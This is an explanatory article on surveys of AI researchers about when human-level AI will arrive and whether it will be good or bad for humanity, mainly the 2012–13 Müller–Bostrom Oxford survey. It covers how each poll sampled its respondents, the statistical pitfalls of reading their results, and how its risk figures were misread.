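# Surveys of AI researchers on human-level AI and its risks, 2014–2017

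## What the surveys tried to measure, and the polls before them

Surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will match human abilities and whether the result will be good or bad for humanity. Public argument between 2014 and 2017 relied mostly on three of them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the first from Oxford in 2012 and 2013 (the Oxford survey). In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of AAAI, the main American society for AI research, a single question (the Etzioni poll). The same year Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences (the 2016 survey).

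A dispute that became public in 2014 turned expert opinion into evidence. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. A year later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) called the book "celebrated" in an essay also titled *Superintelligence*. Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in a newspaper that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Elon Musk gave similar warnings and donated $10 million for research on such risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. But Bostrom is a philosopher, Hawking was a physicist and Musk runs companies, so critics could reply that AI researchers themselves were not worried. A survey can test that claim. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave a similar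 reason for their questionnaire. Some people were concerned and others thought the subject was science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed.

### The terms

"Human-level AI" has no agreed definition, and each poll used its own. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a catalogue from a research project that Grace also writes for, collects the exact wordings. A 1972 poll asked about a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". The Oxford survey asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could meet the Oxford definition long before it met the 2016 one, so dates from different polls may not refer to the same event.

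Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which machines of roughly human ability design better machines, which design better ones again, so that progress becomes very fast. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1962 sketch of this idea by the mathematician I. J. Good. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending more to reach a human baby's and then Newton's, and then teaching the machine about its own construction. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Several questionnaires offer it as the worst option on a scale that starts at "extremely good".

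When human-level AI will arrive and whether it will do harm are separate questions, but much of the later dispute confuses them. One researcher may expect it by 2040 and think it will be nearly harmless, while another may expect it in 2150 and see a one-in-five chance of catastrophe when it comes. A poll about dates would make the first look alarmist and the second sceptical. A distant date affects urgency, since it gives people more time to prepare and perhaps a reason to wait, but it doesn't indicate how the arrival will go. A survey has to ask about harm directly to find out whether researchers are worried.

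### How a forecast survey works, and how it goes wrong

Most of these surveys avoid asking for a single year, because a single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 50% chance by 2050 includes the 10% chance by 2030. That leaves a 40% chance that human-level AI first arrives between 2030 and 2050, and another 40% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100. The researcher thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after 2050, so its absence in 2050 would not by itself show that she was wrong.

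A respondent's probability curve need not reach 100%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever build human-level AI, she cannot name a year by which she thinks it is 90% likely to exist. This matters when analysts turn three points into a smooth curve. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, fitted a standard family of curves to each person's answers and noted that the fit assumes the event eventually happens, which some respondents may not believe.

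A second problem is that when many people's answers are combined, a few very late dates can distort the mean. Say five respondents give their 50% years as 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2500. The median, the middle answer, is 2050. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 2136. If the last answer changes from 2500 to 5000, the mean rises to 2636 and the median is still 2050. No answer can be early enough to offset this, because nobody can forecast a date in the past. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a similar gap in a 2018 conference survey, which asked when there would be an even chance of a broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106.

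An answer of "never" is harder to handle because it can't be averaged with a year, and analysts often drop it. If two people who answered "never" joined the five above, the median would stay at 2050 if they were dropped, but move to 2060 if they were counted as later than any date. The choice makes little difference when only a few people answer "never", but at one conference described below, 41% of the votes were for "never".

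Survey results also depend on who replies. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer think differently from those who do not. A low response rate leaves room for this bias but does not prove that there is any. Suppose a survey goes to 200 researchers, of whom 100 expect human-level AI before 2050 and 100 expect it later. The subject appeals more to the first group, so 60 of them reply, against 20 of the second. The response rate is 40%, and three quarters of the respondents expect human-level AI before 2050, although only half of the invited researchers do. If 20 from each group had replied, the response rate would have been only 20%, but the split would have been exactly right.

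Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote the 1972 critique *What Computers Can't Do*, refused the Oxford questionnaire because of his views on the subject, telling Müller and Bostrom that it was biased and "a waste of time". Analysts can check to some extent whether the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2019 survey had a response rate of 20%, found that respondents had somewhat lower citation scores than nonrespondents and were more likely to work in universities, but saw no alarming bias overall. Such checks can compare only publicly available information, which doesn't include the year by which a nonrespondent would give human-level AI a 50% chance.

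The choice of whom to invite can also bias a survey. Even if everyone at a conference of enthusiasts responds, the results describe only enthusiasts. Most of the early polls have this problem.

### The polls before 2012

The earliest known poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They chose among five horizons for a machine with adult human intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the head counts: nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50, and 26 chose more than 50. (Müller and Bostrom reprint very similar numbers as percentages, but theirs add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts too.) The median of the 63 answers is 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*,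 observed that this does not fit early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism, since most later polls produced shorter estimates of thirty to forty years. But some of those who chose 50 might have said 35 if that had been one of the five options.

Michie's poll also included a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming". So some computer scientists were worried about this four decades before Bostrom's book. Powell (2023) describes a meeting at Lake Como, also in 1972, where Michie, John McCarthy and others predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them. The takeover result is a weak measurement because "substantial" could mean 5% or 50%, and Michie did not report how many people answered.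 AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that his article gives little detail about method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

No comparable poll of AI researchers is known for the next three decades. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference, AI@50, for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer workshop that gave the field its name. Participants used wireless handsets to vote on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "more than 50 years", another 50 were for "never", and 23 (19%) were for a date within 50 years.

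The same audience answered other questions that day, and Müller and Bostrom, who obtained the unpublished results from the organisers, print two more of them. One asked when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 voters, 21% said "never" and about half chose 50 years or less, including five people who thought the understanding already existed. The "never" share was about half that for the earlier question. The two results are compatible, because people could know enough to build a simulation without having built one, but the size of the drop suggests that many voters had balked at the words "every aspect". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a suggestion by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that some voters took the phrase to include consciousness, and that many of the voters were probably students. Voters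 could not give probabilities, and the longest option, "more than 50 years", had no upper limit.

The next two polls collected probabilities, but from a much narrower group of people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the term used by a minority of researchers who aim directly at general ability, while most of the field works on specific problems. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at the AGI conference in March 2009 and published the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research, and the group included six doctoral students and a patent attorney. The median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. For Nobel-quality science, the median date for a 50% chance was 2045. Some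 respondents expected machines to reach the Nobel milestone first, reasoning that passing the Turing test also requires faking human failings.

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel asked about harm more carefully than Michie had. They told respondents to suppose that a machine had passed the Turing test, then asked how likely the outcome was to be negative for humanity if the machine's maker was an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Their magazine account, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reports that answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 respondents put the chance above 60% whoever built the machine. The respondents were themselves trying to build such a machine, and most expected it within decades.

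The sample is tiny, however, and people who think AGI is far off have little reason to attend an AGI conference. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* makes that point and notes that "Turing test" was ambiguous. Respondents who asked were told to assume an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, since a simple chatbot might pass the shorter test, but it is not known what the others assumed.

In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom handed out a survey at a conference on machine intelligence run by their own institute in Oxford. They received 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41% (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*). They defined human-level machine intelligence as able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need creativity, common sense or social skill. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by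 2150. Answers for the 50% year ranged from 2030 to 3050, and one person gave the year 10,000 for 90%. Two respondents thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible.

Answers about consequences clustered at the extremely good and extremely bad ends of the scale because many individuals gave substantial weight to both, not because respondents were split between optimists and pessimists. Giving weight to both is a coherent position that a yes-or-no question about worry would not capture. Sandberg and Bostrom found that respondents who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI tended to expect neutral consequences. This hints that people link timing and danger, even though they are separate questions, but with only 35 responses, one or two people could have produced the correlation.

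Only eight of the 35 participants worked in AI or robotics, and six were philosophers. The report warns that the group was self-selected and that some participants had come together and probably thought alike. Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), wrote in *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

The table lists these polls and three others from the AI Impacts catalogue. The catalogue also lists a poll of 60 people at the 2011 AGI conference, without dates.

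| Year | Poll | Who answered | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | Michie | Computer scientists in or near AI | 63 | Median 50 years (2022) |
| 2005 | Bainbridge | Contributors to technology reports, few of them in AI | 26 | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Conference participants, including students | 123 | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
| 2007 | Klein | Online respondents, mostly AI optimists | 888 | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
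| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | AGI conference participants | 21 | 50% chance by 2040 (Turing test) |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Participants at a machine intelligence conference | 35 | 50% chance by 2050 |
| 2011–12 | Kruel | Interviewees, about half of them in AGI | 37 | 50% chance by 2035 |

The differences in the table may well mean that mainstream researchers expected a longer wait than AGI enthusiasts did, but they can't establish it, because the form of the question changed along with the audience. Michie's computer scientists and the Dartmouth voters picked from a short list of horizons, while the AGI enthusiasts gave years for stated probabilities. Kruel did ask both AGI researchers and others in AI for years at stated probabilities, but he had only 37 answers, and the catalogue gives one set of medians for all of them. Müller and Bostrom, starting in 2012, put the same questions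 to four groups and reported each group's answers separately.

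## The Oxford survey: who was asked and when they expected human-level machines

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses. Most people got an email with a personal link to a one-page web questionnaire, and two reminders if they did not reply. The questionnaire had four questions about the future of AI and three about the respondent. The email to the most-cited researchers said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so recipients could guess that the survey was part of a project about risk.

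### The four groups

The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questionnaire more than a year later, and 43 (49%) answered. Müller and Bostrom describe them as mostly theorists who do no technical work and often distrust claims of easy progress. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the Web, and several of them did not reply. Some people in the group may therefore have ignored the questionnaire because they had little interest in AI, rather than because of their views about it.

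The AGI group came from two linked conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later, and 72 of the 111 participants (65%) answered. Most of these people do technical work. Like the audience of the 2009 AGI conference, they were probably self-selected for optimism. AI Impacts also expects early dates from them because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But they may also know the most about human-level AI, since their work is the closest to it.

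EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could not get its members' individual addresses, so in April 2013 they wrote to its mailing list of about 250 people, and 26 (roughly 10%) answered.

For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took the 100 most-cited authors in AI from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers, in May 2013. They replaced those who had died with the next names on the list, searched the web for email addresses, and received 29 answers. These researchers mostly do technical work and are older than the average academic, and many are based in the United States. The ranking counted citations from all years, so a young researcher whose work had only just become important had little chance of making the list.

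In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review of existing surveys for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) judged TOP100 the only sample free of three faults. In each of the others, most participants were not AI scientists, most were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the participants had not been selected by an objective criterion. The Greek group arguably avoids all three faults too, since its members are published AI researchers with no special tie to AGI, but its 10% response rate is a serious fault.

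Of the 170 responses, 115, or about two thirds, came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and who therefore knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom assume that most of the Greek and TOP100 researchers did not know them, and think the response rates reflect this difference.

The 170 responses probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people, because Müller and Bostrom sent only one questionnaire to people who belonged to more than one group but counted their answers in each group. Of the responses, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers and 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise in technical AI at 6.26 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.85.

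### What counted as high-level machine intelligence

The questionnaire asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine able to do "most human professions" no worse than a typical person would. Müller and Bostrom based the definition on what a machine can do because nobody agrees on what intelligence is or whether it has a single scale. They avoided "human-level intelligence" because they found the phrase elusive and likely to provoke resistance. They chose a new term because existing ones, such as "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial intelligence", would have tied the survey to a particular camp, although "artificial intelligence" does appear in the questionnaire's title. They also thought that a machine meeting the definition would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test.

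They later admitted that they should have said what "most" meant. It could refer to most of the professions that exist, or to the professions in which most people work. A machine that can do hundreds of specialised desk jobs but cannot clean, cook, drive or nurse might pass on the first reading, because such jobs make up a large part of any list of occupations. It might fail on the second, because so many people work in the jobs it cannot do.

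Respondents pointed out more gaps in comments that Müller and Bostrom put online as PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent noted that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" counts as one profession than if "nuclear fission researcher" and hundreds of similar specialities each count separately. The same person asked whether a system built for a single profession would qualify. If so, it was "not entirely clear" that the target had not been reached already. Mark Bishop, a critic of the idea that computation can produce understanding, noted that a researcher might expect separate machines to master separate professions by some year without expecting one machine to master most of them.

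Caspar Bowden asked whether the definition required robots, since a machine could work as an ordinary accountant without a body, but not as a tennis player. Rolf Pfeifer, who works on robotics, noted that new professions keep appearing, so the list would have changed completely by the time such a machine existed. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that the questions seemed to compare machines with people working without help from machines.

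The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a machine that did a nurse's job at a million dollars an hour would count. Muehlhauser proposed a tighter version with a number for each loose term. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. His cost limit is far looser than the 2016 survey's because he was interested in what machines could do, not whether employers would buy them.

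All this makes it hard to say which event the Oxford respondents were dating, but the vagueness did not necessarily bias their dates in one direction. The comments show that some respondents had a collection of specialised programs in mind, while others imagined a single mind able to learn any job. The first group would tend to give earlier dates than the second.

Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, so that people would think about what the task involved before naming a year. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents, and artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40%. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. The groups mostly agreed on the approaches, except for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. It was chosen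 by 46% of the AGI group and nobody in TOP100.

### The dates

For the second question, respondents had to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". They gave the years by which they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI existed, and for each probability they could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". Respondents who feared a world war or an economic collapse had to leave that risk out, so the dates are somewhat earlier than they would be in a forecast that included such risks.

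The table gives the median for each group, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | Responses | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
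| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

The groups agreed most closely on the date for a 10% chance of human-level machines, where their medians were within four years of each other. Their medians for a 90% chance were spread over 28 years. A few very distant answers made the means much later than the medians. At the 90% mark, a single answer of the year 5000 would add about 20 years to the overall mean. The means also hide the difference between the AGI enthusiasts and the most-cited researchers, whose means at the 50% mark were 2073 and 2072.

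The survey's best-known date, the overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level machines, is misleading. Three of the four groups had a median of 2048 or 2050. The overall median matches the AGI group's because that group supplied 72 of the 170 responses (42%), although it made up only 20% of the people invited.

Seven people ticked "never" at the 50% mark, which leaves 163 dates, and the median is the 82nd earliest. The AGI group's median was 2040, so 42 of its 72 responses could have been 2040 or earlier if several people chose exactly that year. In that case, only 40 of the other 98 responses, about two fifths, would have to be 2040 or earlier for the overall median to be 2040. If Müller and Bostrom had left the AGI group out, the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of several groups combined cannot lie outside the range of their separate medians.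 The average of the four group medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 2047.

Some later summaries miss this difference. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all respondents combined. The correct TOP100 medians are 2024, 2050 and 2070. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide to Bostrom's book, contains the same error. Both make the most eminent researchers appear to agree exactly with the whole sample, although their median for an even chance was ten years later.

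In a short version of the paper, published in 2014, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the results showed "an agreement among experts" that AI would probably reach human ability around 2040 to 2050. That fairly describes the medians of the four groups, but individual answers differed much more. The standard deviation of the dates given for a 50% chance was 153 years overall and 110 years in TOP100. Extreme answers inflate those figures, but the comments also vary widely. Hiroshi Yamakawa of Fujitsu expected HLMI between 2017 and 2025, Marios Daoutis thought it was achievable in 50 to 100 years if research were organised differently, and Robert Wenzel, who had attended AI conferences since the 1990s, had seen no significant progress since then.

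Müller and Bostrom reported that far fewer comments were about the difficulty of predicting than about wording good questions. Still, around ten of the roughly 70 comments on the PT-AI site express doubt that anyone can give a good date. Pfeifer found it extremely hard to go beyond "mere guessing". Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, compared HLMI with the mathematician David Hilbert's programme to mechanise mathematics, which looked plausible in 1900 but much less so by 1935, after Gödel's theorem exposed a limit few had foreseen. Kuipers argued that a similar obstacle could appear without warning and that a survey question about years has no good way to record this, though he did not think the theorem itself was a barrier to AI.

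### The "never" answers

Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the medians and means. At least 21 of the 28 did not tick "never" at the 50% mark, so they presumably thought HLMI had at least an even chance of arriving eventually, but less than a 90% chance.

Dropping seven answers hardly affects the median at the 50% mark, but dropping the 28 "never" answers at the 90% mark matters more. Without them there are 142 dates, and the published median of 2075 is the midpoint between the 71st and the 72nd. If "never" counts as later than any year, there are 170 answers and the median is the midpoint between the 85th and the 86th. That is 14 places later in the list, at the year by which 60% of those who gave a date expected a 90% chance of human-level machines. The exact year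 cannot be calculated from the paper's tables alone, because the paper does not print the individual answers. If the dates follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve with a longer tail on the late side) with the published median and mean, the new median would be around 2100. That is probably somewhat too late, because a handful of huge answers pull up the mean, but the true figure could easily be a decade or more after 2075.

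The paper also does not break down the "never" answers by group, which could matter for TOP100, whose 90% median of 2070 is only 20 years after its 50% median. If, say, eight of the 29 ticked "never" at the 90% mark, 2070 would be the 11th of 21 dates, while the median of all 29 answers would be the 15th, which might be much later.

Bostrom, who co-authored the survey, thought the median 90% dates from respondents who named a year were too early. In a passage from his book quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he wrote that a 10% probability of no HLMI by 2075 or even 2100 "seems too low".

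When asked about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believes that literally should answer "never" at all three probabilities, but only two people did so at the 10% mark. Perhaps some respondents meant that no single method would be enough, or that progress would come from something not on the list. Müller and Bostrom do not discuss the discrepancy.

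They promised to publish the raw data so readers could draw their own conclusions. By November 2026 the results page on the PT-AI site contained only a reference to the paper, though Muehlhauser's list of sources includes an archived copy of the data file.

### The people who did not answer

Müller and Bostrom themselves raised the most serious objection to their sample, that people who think HLMI is unlikely, or a confused idea, have less reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. They quote a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, who was invited because he had been a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference. He thought talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". He would presumably have given very late dates or ticked "never", so his refusal kept those answers out of the results. Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this bias by asking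 people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile.

Some sceptics did respond. Bishop wrote that the wording forced him to answer "never" to the question about dates, and he suspected an over-optimistic bias in any sample not drawn from a broad range of engineers working in AI. An anonymous respondent thought that AI would "go nowhere" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. His complaint is fair for the later questions, on superintelligence and the effects on humanity, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, but it is weaker for the question about dates, where a disbeliever could tick "never". On his blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander praised the 2016 survey because it "didn't oversample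 experts at weird futurist conferences" as the Oxford survey had. Oren Etzioni criticised the Oxford sample on similar grounds in 2016.

To find out whether the majority who had not responded thought differently, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased towards early dates, and the Greek group because they could not tell which members had replied. Three people answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

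The paper reports only how far these late replies differed from the earlier ones, but the dates can be calculated from those differences. The two TOP100 researchers gave, on average, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2015, a 50% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2030. Both expected it well before their group's median. The PT-AI participant gave a 10% date of 2031 and a 90% date in the 2240s. The 50% date is either 2083 or 2103, depending on which of two published differences is used. Müller and Bostrom describe this person's estimates as earlier than the group's mean but later than its median. The median is the better comparison because a few extreme answers pull up the mean. This person's 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 8, 55 and 169 years later than the group's medians.

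Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. Muehlhauser counted the two TOP100 replies as "some evidence", though not much. Even that may overstate their value. If 70% of the TOP100 non-respondents expected an even chance of HLMI only after 2050, two picked at random would still both give dates no later than 2050 about 9% of the time. If the non-respondents were evenly split, this would happen 25% of the time. The two replies therefore slightly favour an even split over a 70% majority, but they cannot rule out either. The two were also not really a random pick, because the other 15 whom Müller and Bostrom pressed did not reply, and someone who responds to a personal email may differ from someone who, like Dreyfus, thinks the whole exercise is a waste of time.

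About 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents gave 2050 or earlier as the year by which human-level machines had an even chance of existing. The share for the whole group would be 15% if all 71 non-respondents expected a later date, and 86% if they all expected 2050 or earlier. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the answers alone cannot narrow the range, and three extra replies would barely narrow it.

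If enthusiasm for the subject strongly affected the dates, the AGI group's dates should be far from those of the other groups. They were earlier than TOP100's by two years at the 10% mark, ten at the 50% mark and five at the 90% mark. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* made a similar comparison using public predictions and estimated that selecting for optimists could move the median by a few decades at most. So inviting the AGI conferences distorted the Oxford results only moderately. However, the comparison cannot detect a bias that all four groups share. If only the people who found the topic interesting replied in every group, all the medians would be too early, and the gaps between them would look just as small.

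Müller and Bostrom hoped that someone would later repeat the same questionnaire to see how opinion changed. In July 2014 they put a version online for the general public (*Questionnaire*, 2014). Muehlhauser also wanted the survey repeated, every three to five years, with a larger list of perhaps 300 top-cited researchers and more effort to get replies.

The paper says that the survey aimed to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions, and that the results should be taken with "some grains of salt". Given that aim, the objection that AI researchers are bad at forecasting does not undermine the survey, since it can record an opinion accurately even if the opinion is wrong. Selection remains a problem, however, because a record of what experts think depends on hearing from a fair sample of them. The letter to the TOP100 researchers said that the questionnaire would reflect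 researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of the 100 did not reply.

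## The Oxford survey on harm, and how its figures were used

The Oxford survey also included questions on whether machines would go far beyond human ability soon after HLMI, and whether humanity would then be better or worse off. For both, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist".

### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years of it. They reported the answers as forecasts of superintelligence, although Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence is stricter than "most professions". The table gives the medians.

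| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

All four groups thought a jump to superintelligence within two years of HLMI unlikely. Like the overall date of 2040, the overall median of 75% for 30 years depends heavily on the AGI group. No other group's median was above 60%, and the average of the four medians is 64%. Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but at least half of the TOP100 respondents gave this a probability of 50% or less. Individual answers for the 30-year period varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points around a mean of 62%. If everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, with the same mean, the standard deviation would have been 49 points.

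The survey did not ask when superintelligence would arrive, but Tim Urban estimated a date in a popular 2015 essay on his blog, Wait But Why. In a passage excerpted in Toph's Notes, he estimated from the 10% and 75% answers that superintelligence would follow HLMI by about 20 years, and added this to the overall median of 2040 for HLMI to get 2060. He called this the opinion at the centre of the world of AI experts. The same method gives 2080 for the TOP100 group, whose median answers were 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Both dates are rough, because adding two medians does not generally give the median of the total.

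### The answers on long-run impact

The last of the four questions was how positive or negative the overall impact of HLMI on humanity would be "in the long run". Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five outcomes, and the web form showed the running total in red until it equaled 100. The table gives the mean percentage for each outcome, and the last column adds the two bad outcomes.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Roughly neutral | Bad on balance | Existential catastrophe ("extremely bad") | Both bad outcomes |
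| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

Every group gave the two good outcomes more probability than the two bad ones, though the margin in PT-AI was only six points. The groups gave similar probabilities to an "on balance bad" outcome, but their probabilities for catastrophe differed by up to a factor of four. Members of the AGI group were the keenest to build general AI and expected it soonest, but they still gave catastrophe a 24% probability, three times the TOP100 figure.

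That group also thought superintelligence much more likely to follow HLMI, which may explain why it gave so little probability to a neutral result. Another possible explanation is that one of the two conferences its members came from was about the impacts and risks of AGI, and may have attracted people who already worried about the subject or made attendees worry more.

Müller and Bostrom described the split as between "theoretical" groups (PT-AI and AGI) and "technical" ones (EETN and TOP100). But most of the AGI participants do technical work too. PT-AI and AGI clearly share a connection to Müller and Bostrom's own conferences.

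### "About one in three"

In the paper's abstract, Müller and Bostrom summarize this table by saying that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three". They left this wording unchanged when Müller posted the paper online again in August 2025. It is a fair rounding of 31%, but it is easy to misunderstand in several ways.

The "one in three" figure combines two very different outcomes, one "on balance bad" and the other a threat to humanity's survival. The questionnaire did not define "on balance bad", which could cover lasting mass unemployment or a dictatorship with effective surveillance. This milder outcome accounts for 13 of the 31 percentage points in the whole sample and 13 of the 21 in TOP100, the group of most-cited researchers, which leaves 18 and 8 points for the threat to survival. Reading "one in three" as the experts' estimate of that threat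 therefore nearly doubles the figure for the whole sample and quadruples the figure for TOP100.

The overall figure also depends on how many people from each group replied. If each group counted equally, the total for both bad outcomes would be 28% and the figure for catastrophe 14%. If only the Greek and TOP100 researchers counted, the total would be 20%. The AGI group supplied 42% of the responses but about 60% of the total probability assigned to catastrophe. No weighting is obviously correct, since the four groups were not meant to form a cross-section of the field. For a claim about leading AI researchers, though, the relevant figure is one in five, based on 29 people.

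The published 18% for catastrophe may be slightly too high. Weighting the four group means by their numbers of responses gives 17.0%, and Bostrom gave the combined mean as 17.2% in an endnote to *Superintelligence*. The same weighting raises "on balance bad" to 13.6%, so the total of the two barely changes.

The estimate is also conditional on HLMI existing, and it has no deadline. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 21% chance of turning out badly whenever it arrives, then she puts the chance that it arrives by 2050 and turns out badly at only about 10%. The condition matters less over the very long run, since only seven of the 170 respondents ticked "never" when asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing.

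The headline figure may also understate respondents' worry about superintelligence. In the abstract, "this development" refers to the move to superintelligence, and the results appear under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but the question asked about the impact of HLMI. Respondents therefore had to average over futures with and without superintelligence. Suppose a respondent believes that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and that it has a 50% chance of ever following HLMI. If she answers 8% for catastrophe, she must think the chance is 16% once superintelligence exists. The survey does not show how many respondents reasoned this way.

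Finally, these are means, while the survey's other headline figures are medians. If five people put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 75%, the mean is 18% and the median is 5%. Bostrom's book charts the medians of the same results. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* points out that he "renormalized" them, meaning he scaled the five medians to add up to 100%. Neither method is wrong. A mean gives full weight to a worried minority, which makes sense if they might be right, while a median is closer to what a typical respondent thinks.

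### How 18% became "18% of experts"

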